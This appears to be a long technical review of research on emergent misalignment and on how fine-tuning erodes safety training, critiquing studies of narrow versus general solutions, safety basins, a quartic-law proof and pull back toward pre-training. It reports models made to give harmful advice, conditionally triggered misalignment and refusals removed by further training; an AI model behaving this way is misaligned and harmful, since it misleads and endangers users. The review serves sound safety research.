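In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) ask why models don't learn only the narrow task. They note that the experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the broad effect. The figures below come from their 2025 forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

GPT-4o generated harmless medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 of the wrong answers gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

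Mixing in good advice from other fields failed to confine the misalignment to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Reducing that share to about a twelfth eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

Soligo and colleagues therefore penalised changes outside medicine directly. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a similar question with good and bad answers in another field, such as finance. The researchers then trained the model to minimise

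(cross-entropy on the bad medical advice) + c × (KL divergence from the original model in other fields)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Some models trained with a smaller c also seemed to misbehave only in medicine, but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the broad behaviour too weakly for it to show. They were excluded, and the researchers compared only solutions that passed this scaling check.

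A model that gives no misaligned answers to general questions may still misbehave outside the field it was fine-tuned on. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

### Comparing the two solutions

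Soligo and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They compared the narrow and general solutions for three kinds of adapter, each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 1 and rank 32, which add the product AB of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. At rank 1, AB is one column multiplied by one row, and at rank 32 it is the sum of 32 such products.

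*Efficiency* means reaching a low loss with an adapter that has a small parameter norm, or length. The researchers multiplied each trained adapter by a range of factors, which changes its norm but not its direction, and measured the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The general solution typically had its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow solution did. Its lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

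So the model that misbehaves everywhere is also better at imitating the bad medical advice. Unlike the simpler solution in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument, the general solution loses no accuracy, so more medical data of the same kind would only favor it more.

*Stability*, in this study, means robustness to parameter changes. The researchers replaced an adapter's weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

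where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y is as long as x, this rotates the adapter without changing its length. An ε of 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees, and an ε of 0.5 turns it by 30. At every noise level and for every kind of adapter, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

This result partly overlaps with the efficiency result, because the noise is proportional to the adapter's length. In a direction with curvature h, a small ε raises the loss by about ½hε²‖x‖². If the narrow adapter is 1.5 times as long as the general one, its loss rises 2.25 times as much even with the same curvature. Adding noise of the same absolute size to both adapters would show how much of the difference comes from the shape of the landscape.

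The researchers also tested whether the narrow solution persists without the penalty. When they continued training from that solution on the medical data, both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters reverted to the general solution.

At a minimum of the combined loss, the slope of the medical loss balances the slope of the penalty, so removing the penalty should move the weights. Training could have settled at a better narrow solution nearby, but it continued to the general one, so no barrier on that route was high enough to stop it. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually produced a narrow one, so each solution persists only under its own training loss.

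The general solution may not persist under other kinds of training either, though this is hard to measure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again.

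### Pre-training data and degeneracy

Soligo and colleagues also found that, for a given adapter length, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pre-training text more than the narrow solution did. According to the forum post, it also moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions.

Soligo and colleagues suggest that pre-training gives models an efficient representation of misalignment, so a small push along it has large effects. This is plausible, but they did no pre-training experiments to test it. In slides from a 2025 talk, they also say that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

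The pre-training result makes it harder to explain emergent misalignment as a preference for flat directions. For a small change in the weights, the KL divergence from the original model is about half the squared length of the change times the Fisher information along its direction. A direction that changes predictions on pre-training text a lot for its length therefore has high Fisher information on that text. The general solution can still be robust to noise on medical data, because the noise test uses different data and starts from the fine-tuned weights.

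Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the LLC for either solution. Nadaf's measurements come closest. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then had it process the same responses after each. He used the differences in the model's internal activity to identify "persona" directions. He then used published misaligned models to construct corresponding directions in the weights, and measured how a loss based on the model's behaviour grew along them.

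The loss grew with an exponent of 2.001 along these persona directions and 2.002 along random ones, which is ordinary quadratic growth in both cases. The method returned 4.00 on a test case designed to have an exponent of 4. Total curvature was about seven times as high along the persona directions as along random ones. Nadaf found no degeneracy that would make misalignment easy to reach, but he measured one model before fine-tuning, so the geometry around the narrow and general solutions could differ.

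Estimating the LLC of the narrow solution would be difficult. If the sampler used only the medical loss, it would tend to drift downhill towards the general solution, and the estimate could be negative. Including the penalty would keep the sampler near the narrow solution, but the estimate would be for a different loss landscape.

The LLC might not determine which solution has the lower free energy anyway. Suppose the general solution's loss is 0.1 lower per answer. Over 6,000 answers, this lowers its free energy by 600, and the narrow solution's LLC would have to be about 69 lower to offset this.

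### Why the general solution might fit better

The rule "give bad advice" might be simpler than "give bad advice if the question is medical", but surprisingly, it also fits the medical data better. One of the researchers suggested in a comment on the forum post that the narrow model's "if medical" condition sometimes fails to trigger on a medical question. Suppose this happens on one question in a hundred, and the model then treats the question normally, giving the bad answer only a thousandth of its usual probability. This adds 6.9 to the loss on each of those questions, or about 0.07 to the average loss.

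One commenter doubted that misfires would be common, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could err on the side of "yes". Another participant replied that uncertainty alone would be enough to raise the narrow model's loss. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. If the narrow model is only 95 per cent sure that its condition applies, it has to give the bad answer about 5 per cent less probability, which raises the loss by about 0.05. If this explanation is right, models should be less confident in bad advice when a question seems less medical. The second participant called the explanation a hypothesis and thought this prediction was worth testing.

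The difference in loss may exaggerate the general solution's advantage over the best possible narrow one. As another commenter pointed out, the researchers trained the narrow solution with an extra penalty, and adding a second objective usually makes a model worse at the first. The reversion experiment is stronger evidence, because training could improve the narrow solution once the penalty was removed.

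The data themselves may also suggest a general rule. GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers under instructions to produce "subtle" misalignment. A commenter thought it unsurprising that a model would learn a two-sentence instruction more easily than it would learn when to apply it.

Such instructions can't be the whole explanation, because broad misalignment also appears after training on answers written by people. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken earlier safety training even when the new data are harmless.

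Nadaf's interventions support the idea that fine-tuning reuses something already in the model. When he removed the persona directions from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal did not produce a narrow solution.

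### How much depends on the adapter

Efficiency depends on a measure of length. A low-rank adapter is a product of two matrices, A and B, so multiplying A by ten and dividing B by ten can change the measured length without changing the adapter's effect. These comparisons can therefore have the same rescaling problem as sharpness. The steering vector avoids this problem because it isn't a product. The general solution was also more efficient and more robust with the steering vector, so rescaling probably doesn't explain the main result.

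The preference for the general solution depends partly on which weights are trained. In a reply under the forum post, the researchers said that general misalignment was easiest to produce with an adapter in the middle layers. A low-rank adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 could produce a narrow solution, although the model then gave bad medical advice less often.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that small adapters cause the broad misalignment. On this view, an adapter with few weights can't build a new habit of writing insecure code, so it amplifies an existing malicious persona that would write such code. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate adapter sizes, because a very small adapter might not learn much and a large one could learn the specific habit.

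Cundy trained models on insecure code with 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, using three random seeds for each. Average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as he had predicted. But the rates were only around 2 per cent, and two questions accounted for most of the effect. Models with high-rank adapters were still misaligned, so the limited size of adapters can't be the only cause.

### Whether there is one general solution

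Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets represent misalignment in nearly the same way. For each model, they took the difference between its average internal activity on misaligned and aligned answers, which gives a direction. The cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement doesn't extend to all datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3 per cent.

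Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models misbehave less when prompts are less like the fine-tuning data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 prompts were from the centre of that data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning was −0.73. This overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a model that has become evil regardless of the prompt.

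The format of the training data also matters. The researchers rewrote datasets without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returned the same advice. This cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. "Narrow" and "general" therefore seem to be two ends of a range, and format affects where a model falls on it.

### Training schedules and added data

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, with or without restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

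With only 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful topics, so the larger differences were probably noise. Lower training loss mostly went with worse alignment. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether all the runs had reached the same minimum or different minima that were all misaligned, and they left measuring sharpness to future work.

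This search would have missed the kind of narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found, because that solution has a higher training loss than the general one. The null result shows that these schedules didn't produce a model that was both better aligned and better at the training task, but it doesn't rule out narrow solutions.

Changing the data had a much larger effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice in several ways:

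| Change to training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the medical data themselves | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% extra ordinary examples, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% extra ordinary examples, chosen to oppose misalignment | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The last row uses examples selected because an aligned model predicted their answers much better than deliberately misaligned models did. The KL penalty also suppressed the medical misbehaviour because, unlike Soligo and colleagues' penalty, it applied to medical answers. Each figure comes from a single run.

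Five per cent of this dataset is only about 270 examples, so a nearly narrow solution is easy to reach if a few examples penalise the general one. That count is the same order of magnitude as the few hundred distinguishing examples in the free energy calculation, although that calculation used an invented difference in complexity. It is unclear why ordinary examples worked here when Soligo and colleagues' good advice from other fields did not, but the two groups used different models and different kinds of added data.

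Low rates of misaligned answers to general questions can be misleading, as with the fish recipes. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

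## How fine-tuning erodes safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training on harmless data often weakens the refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Training on harmful examples removes refusals even faster.

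Fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca can erode safety training, which is puzzling because Alpaca contains no instructions to stop refusing. A model's weights can also change in billions of directions, most of which should have little to do with refusals. Safety training seems robust to random parameter changes but doesn't persist when training continues.

### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They added random noise to the weights of four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights. At each noise level, they posed 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no refusal phrase. The models refused as reliably as before up to a certain distance from their original weights. Beyond that distance, refusals collapsed almost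 immediately, although the models still wrote fluently.

The VISAGE score is a model's average safety when random noise, up to half the size of its weights, is added to them. It can distinguish between models that otherwise look equally safe. Without noise, the four models complied with between 0.19 and 2.5 per cent of a longer list of harmful requests. Llama 2 had the lowest rate, but Llama 3 had the higher VISAGE score. Models with higher scores also tended to be safer after fine-tuning.

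Peng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning breaks safety by moving a model out of its basin, and that a model that stays inside keeps refusing harmful requests. This is partly true by definition, since the basin is the region where the model refuses them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this idea. It measures a model's drift during fine-tuning by the fall in its VISAGE score, and warns that a single large step could move the model out of the basin. Many small steps can do the same if they keep pointing in the same direction.

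*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the measurements to mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and compared three kinds of direction. Random directions gave flat basins with steep edges. In the most damaging direction the researchers found, even the smallest step they tested destroyed every ability they measured. Directions from actual fine-tuning fell in between. The path from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version looked much like a random direction, while the path produced by training on Alpaca had a narrower basin.

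The direction can also matter for one ability and not another. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the insecure code used in research on emergent misalignment than along the gradient from secure code. The basin for general knowledge was about equally wide in both directions.

Chen and colleagues report with 99 per cent confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves the safety score unchanged in more than 90 per cent of random directions. The noise level is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the size of this basin as 0.003 and, in an appendix, as 0.03. In the paper's raw scores along one random direction, safety stayed at its maximum only up to 0.001, and the coding score reached zero by 0.006.

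Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because random noise almost always moves the weights very little along a small set of sensitive directions. If refusals depend on 1,000 of seven billion directions, a random step has only about 1/2,600 of its length in those 1,000. A training step can have a much larger share of its length there because it follows a gradient.

Whether the basins appear also depends on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues found them when they marked each answer right or wrong, but the landscape was smooth when they used the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. A threshold could explain the difference. If a refusal is 20 times as likely as compliance and noise reduces this to 2 times, a model that always picks the likelier answer still refuses. It complies only once the ratio drops below 1, so a gradual change in probability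 can cause a sudden change in the pass/fail score.

Chen and colleagues argue that the way answers are scored doesn't fully explain the basins, because the wording of an answer often changes inside a basin's flat region while the answer stays correct. But whether a reworded answer counts as correct can still depend on a threshold, so their observation doesn't establish how much of the basin's shape comes from the scoring.

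### What a basin guarantees

A basin does provide a mathematical guarantee, though a weak one. Instead of the model itself, consider a smoothed version that adds Gaussian noise of width σ to every weight before it answers. Let p be its average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance r, the smoothed model's score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

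where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chen and colleagues take this result from work on protecting image classifiers against altered inputs, and apply it to changes in a model's weights. It holds for every direction, including the worst one.

With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.61 if the weights move by 0.003, and to 0.02 if they move by 0.01. Training Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca moved its weights by 0.25 at the lower of two learning rates and by 3.14 at the higher. The smallest move in any of the paper's runs was 0.071, so the guarantee is practically zero for all of them.

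Noise of width 0.003 in seven billion weights has a total length of about 251, which is 80 times the longer Alpaca move of 3.14. Chen and colleagues infer from this that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. But the noise's length combines small movements in billions of directions. In any one direction chosen beforehand, the noise typically moves the model by only about 0.003, so the experiment doesn't test a move of 3.14 along the path that training takes.

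### How harmless training could drift into harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose how an update that starts out harmless could still damage refusals later. They measure safety by the average log-probability a model assigns to a set of reference answers, such as refusals. The safety loss is the fall in this average during fine-tuning.

Suppose that the model starts out perfectly aligned, giving the reference answers exactly the right probabilities. The safety loss is then the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. It is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it has no linear term. If Δ is the change in the weights, then for small changes

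safety loss ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix on the safety examples. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition makes three demands on F and the fine-tuning loss:

1. F has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest are negligible. The corresponding eigenvectors are the sensitive directions.
2. The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive directions at the start.
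3. The vector Hg does have a component there, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Its length, after weighting by the square root of F, is at least γ.

Now let the model follow the gradient in very small steps, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights begin to move by −tg. This movement changes the gradient itself, from g to about g − tHg. Adding up the movement gives

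Δ = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

In the sensitive directions the first term almost vanishes, so the weighted drift is at least ½γt². Putting this into the quadratic formula gives a safety loss of about ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would therefore multiply the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues call this a quartic law and propose that it explains why safety can seem stable and then fail suddenly.

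An example with two weights, w and s, illustrates the mechanism. The new task depends on w, refusals depend on s, and both weights start at 0. Near this point, the fine-tuning loss is −w + 0.1ws and the safety loss is 50s². At first the slope of the fine-tuning loss in s is zero, so training changes only w. But as w grows, that slope becomes 0.1w, and s drifts to about −0.05w². The safety loss is then about 0.125w⁴, which is 0.008 at w = 0.5 and 0.125 at w = 1.

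### A gap in the proof

The quadratic formula omits terms that can be as large as a constant times the cube of the distance the model moves. The model drifts only a distance of order t² in the sensitive directions, but it moves a distance of order t overall, mostly in other directions, so the omitted terms can be of order t³. The predicted loss is of order t⁴. When t is 0.01, t³ is 100 times t⁴, so the error could be much larger than the predicted loss at small t, where the law is supposed to hold.

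The appendices don't close this gap. The proof of the quartic law subtracts a term of order t³ and drops it without justification. A later appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but its proof also drops a cubic term without justification. Another appendix replaces the assumption of perfect alignment with a weaker one, but the weaker assumption includes the same cubic error.

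The law can fail even when all three parts of the condition hold. It fails in the two-weight example if the safety loss is changed to 50(s + 0.05w²)², which is a KL divergence for a model whose output is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 10(s + 0.05w²). The Fisher matrix at the starting point and the fine-tuning loss stay the same. But as s drifts to −0.05t², the term 0.05w² grows and almost entirely cancels it, so at t = 1 the safety loss is about 0.0000008 instead of 0.125.

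Here the training path bends, and the valley of safe solutions bends with it, much as the curve ab = 1 bends away from its tangent. When the initial movement leaves the safe answers exactly unchanged to first order, the cubic error shrinks to order t⁴, but that is still as large as the predicted loss. A correct version of the law would also have to assume that the valley and the path don't bend together. The drift may well be common in practice, but the paper doesn't prove its claim that drift makes damage "structurally inevitable."

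The result also depends on the model starting out perfectly aligned. If some small change to the weights could still improve the model's safety, the safety loss has a linear term, which is larger than all the others when t is small. Fine-tuning could then make the model either safer or less safe from the first step. The weaker assumption in the appendix doesn't cover this case because it also rules out a linear term. A small initial overlap with the sensitive directions also adds a loss proportional to t², so the fourth-power growth could appear only after the drift became larger than that overlap.

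### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to check the claim that the Fisher matrix has a few large eigenvalues. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they treated each weight matrix separately and projected its gradients onto a few thousand random directions. A few eigenvalues dominated in every type of layer.

They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an "overlap score" for each run. This puts the final weight change into the quadratic form of the safety Fisher matrix. A second language model rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the ratings for four of the datasets, with full fine-tuning first and LoRA adapters second:

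| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 / 2.07 | 1.77 / 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 / 2.68 | 1.76 / 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 / 3.63 | 1.38 / 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 / 3.92 | 3.65 / 2.46 |

In full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the ordinary ones, but it failed on a set of Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety. The maths problems also fit the theory poorly. Springer and colleagues count them among the benign, low-overlap data, yet training on them raised Qwen's rating nearly as much as training on bad medical advice did.

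With LoRA adapters, the overlap score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture, or that the score misses the second-order drift. Both are possible, but a theory meant to explain why low-rank adapters fail should predict which ones will. They also state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, although two of the Llama adapters scored 1.10, below the original model's 1.11.

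None of this tests the quartic law itself. The overlap score uses only the final weight change, so it can't show how the loss grew during training or whether the first update avoided the sensitive directions. The score also grows with the square of the distance moved, so part of its success may come from detecting runs that changed the weights more. Measuring γ, the strength of the second-order drift, would have taken too much compute for models of this size.

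### Flatter after safety training, sharper after fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues describe safety as resting in a region of sharp curvature. A later study by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), *When Safety Routing Breaks*, complicates this description. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B additional safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, which reduced the models' rate of harmful answers on a standard test to zero. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and the rate rose to 85.7 per cent for the Llama model trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6 per cent for the one trained on 10,000. The corresponding rates for Qwen were 72.4 and 67.5 per cent.

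General abilities held up better, especially in the Qwen model. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 per cent, the Qwen model with 256 safety examples fell from 74.0 to 70.9 per cent, while its Llama counterpart fell from 66.5 to 52.5 per cent. Llama's loss of refusals was therefore part of a broader decline in performance.

Guo and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix for refusals before safety training, after it, and after the ordinary fine-tuning. Before safety training, the largest eigenvalue in a layer's weight matrices made up 49 per cent of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. This concentration supports the claim that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions. But safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, so the aligned model was much flatter than the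 original.

Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then changed the curvature unevenly. The middle layers became flatter still, but in the last layer the largest eigenvalue of one weight matrix rose 11.2-fold. The same kind of fine-tuning raised it only about 1.2-fold in a model trained on science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning has damaged a late step that "routes" this recognition to a refusal.

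Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They copied the last layer's activity at the start of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing. But a model chooses its next token using only the last layer's output, so copying that output would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage was.

Refusals return easily after fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the model can still recognise harmful requests, since a model that had lost this ability could hardly recover so quickly. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Making the model begin its answer with an apology helped even without further training, cutting the rate of harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model with 10,000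 safety examples and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one with 256.

### Whether the accounts fit together

The three geometric accounts are largely compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues found that the landscape is flat in random directions, but a few other directions could still be very sensitive. *AsFT* (2025) likewise reports that the safety basin is wide along the line from the unaligned model's weights to the aligned model's, and narrow in harmful directions across that line. Guo and colleagues found that the sensitive directions account for a large share of the curvature, but the total curvature can still be small.

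The flattening may largely reflect the model's growing confidence in its refusals. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, where the model refuses with probability q, this squared gradient is proportional to (1 − q)². That factor falls from 0.25 when q is 0.5 to 0.0025 when q is 0.95, so the estimated curvature can fall a hundredfold just because refusals become more probable. A classifier can become flatter through overconfidence in the same way.

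If so, the later sharpening could be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause, because any training that makes refusals less likely would raise (1 − q)² again. Guo and colleagues measured the curvature only after fine-tuning, when refusals had already failed. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because it would change the curvature of all layers by roughly the same factor, whereas the middle layers became flatter and the last one sharper. Measuring the curvature and the refusal rate after every few steps would show which changes first.

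The results are harder to reconcile with the quartic law. The law holds the Fisher matrix fixed at its starting value, and its extension treats later changes in the matrix as a modest correction, but an elevenfold increase in curvature within 100 examples is too large to treat that way. The aligned model is also flat, so a given drift should do less damage at first than the phrase "sharp curvature" implies.

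A combined account is still possible, in which safety training makes the model confident in its refusals, flattening the loss landscape but leaving the model dependent on a few directions. Ordinary fine-tuning would then follow structured gradients that move the model along some of these directions, either immediately or after a delay. The probability of refusing would fall smoothly but look like a sudden collapse on a pass/fail test. Each part of this account has some support, but nobody has yet tracked all of them in a single training run.

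Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. For the Llama model with 256 safety examples, this selection lowered the rate of harmful answers to 54 per cent, from 83 per cent with random Alpaca examples. With a different selection method, the model with 10,000 safety examples did slightly worse than it did with random Alpaca examples. Avoiding a direct conflict at the start therefore helps somewhat but doesn't keep the model safe. Second-order drift would predict this, but a small conflict remaining in the selected examples could also explain it.

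### A pull back towards pre-training

A different explanation emphasises how much data each stage of training uses. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuned models are "elastic" and tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. The paper treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits.

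Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large pre-training dataset, a small alignment dataset and a much smaller third dataset that represents later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pre-training dataset is 100,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, compression of the alignment data worsens about 100,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

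The theorem needs strong assumptions. It treats text as sequences of zeros and ones, requires each dataset to follow a particular statistical distribution, and assumes that the model perfectly captures the data up to some depth. Most importantly, it assumes the model is fitted to all three datasets at once, each weighted by its size. Real training uses the datasets one after another, and the latest one has much more influence than its share of the data. Guo and colleagues' Llama model was pre-trained on trillions of tokens, yet training on only 256 safety examples was enough to stop it from giving harmful answers. Dataset size alone therefore can't determine how strongly a model retains what it has learned.

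The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. When Ji and colleagues trained aligned models further, the aligned behaviour weakened quickly at first, then much more slowly once the models were close to their pre-training behaviour. Models with more alignment training also returned to that behaviour faster when the researchers trained them in the opposite direction. This suggests that the models are reverting to their earlier behaviour rather than drifting at random.

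But the quick recovery of refusals shows that the model's behavior changes easily in both directions. If pre-training exerted a strong pull, ten safety examples should not be enough to overcome it. Pre-training may instead give a model the ability both to refuse and to comply, and a little further training of either kind may change which one dominates. This would also fit the evidence that emergent misalignment uses something already present in the model.

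The two lines of research conflict on the effects of scale. Ji and colleagues found that elasticity increases with model size and the amount of pre-training data. Chen and colleagues found that larger models have wider basins, and inferred that they are more robust to fine-tuning. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had hardly any basin, while the 32-billion version had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version. The elasticity results come from actual fine-tuning, so they are more direct evidence about persistence than basin width in random directions.

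### Protecting refusals with flatter solutions

If sharpness makes refusals fragile, training that seeks flat solutions should protect them. Guo and colleagues tested this with a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that uses adaptive sharpness, and compared it with LoRA adapters. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from models that had received 10,000 safety examples, averaged over two random seeds:

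| Model and amount of Alpaca data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive sharpness-aware | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 examples | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama, 5,000 examples | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, 100 examples | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, 5,000 examples | 57.6 | 34.2 | 16.7 |

Seeking flatness helped in every row, but the models still answered between a quarter and a half of the harmful requests. For the Llama model with only 256 safety examples, it reduced the rate after 100 Alpaca examples slightly, from 85.7 to 77.6 per cent. LoRA protected refusals better although it isn't designed to find flat solutions, so limiting how the weights can change may matter more than flatness. LoRA's protection also weakened as the amount of data increased.

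The comparison also used evidently destructive settings for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on 5,000 examples this way, the Llama model scored 27.6 on the general knowledge test, close to guessing, while the LoRA version scored 63.2. Milder settings might have preserved more of the refusals. A fair test would compare the methods at the point where each had learned the new task equally well.

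Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin during pre-training. Their method, called GO, adds Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each gradient, so the model learns to work under noise. They pre-trained a small GPT-2 with GO and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its loss on the original text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while the loss of a model with standard pre-training rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The GO model learned the new data about as quickly as the standard one and forgot less than models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. But it had no safety training, so the experiment tested forgetting in general.

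Other methods rely on knowing which directions are sensitive. *AsFT* uses the direction from the unaligned to the aligned weights to keep fine-tuning inside the narrow safety basin. Springer and colleagues object that methods which block a fixed set of directions will stop working as the sensitive directions rotate, and call for methods that track the curvature during training. They haven't built one, and the computation needed to measure second-order drift is an obstacle.

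They also argue that better data can't fix the problem, since it lies in the geometry, but the measured results suggest that data can help, at least with refusals. Peng and colleagues found that adding safe examples to harmful fine-tuning data preserved a model's safety. In Guo and colleagues' models, the 10 to 50 examples that restored refusals worked better than any of the changes to the training method. Restoring refusals this way had little effect on general abilities in most cases, although one Llama model lost more than ten points on a reading test. Guo and colleagues didn't report whether the restored refusals would survive another round of ordinary fine-tuning.
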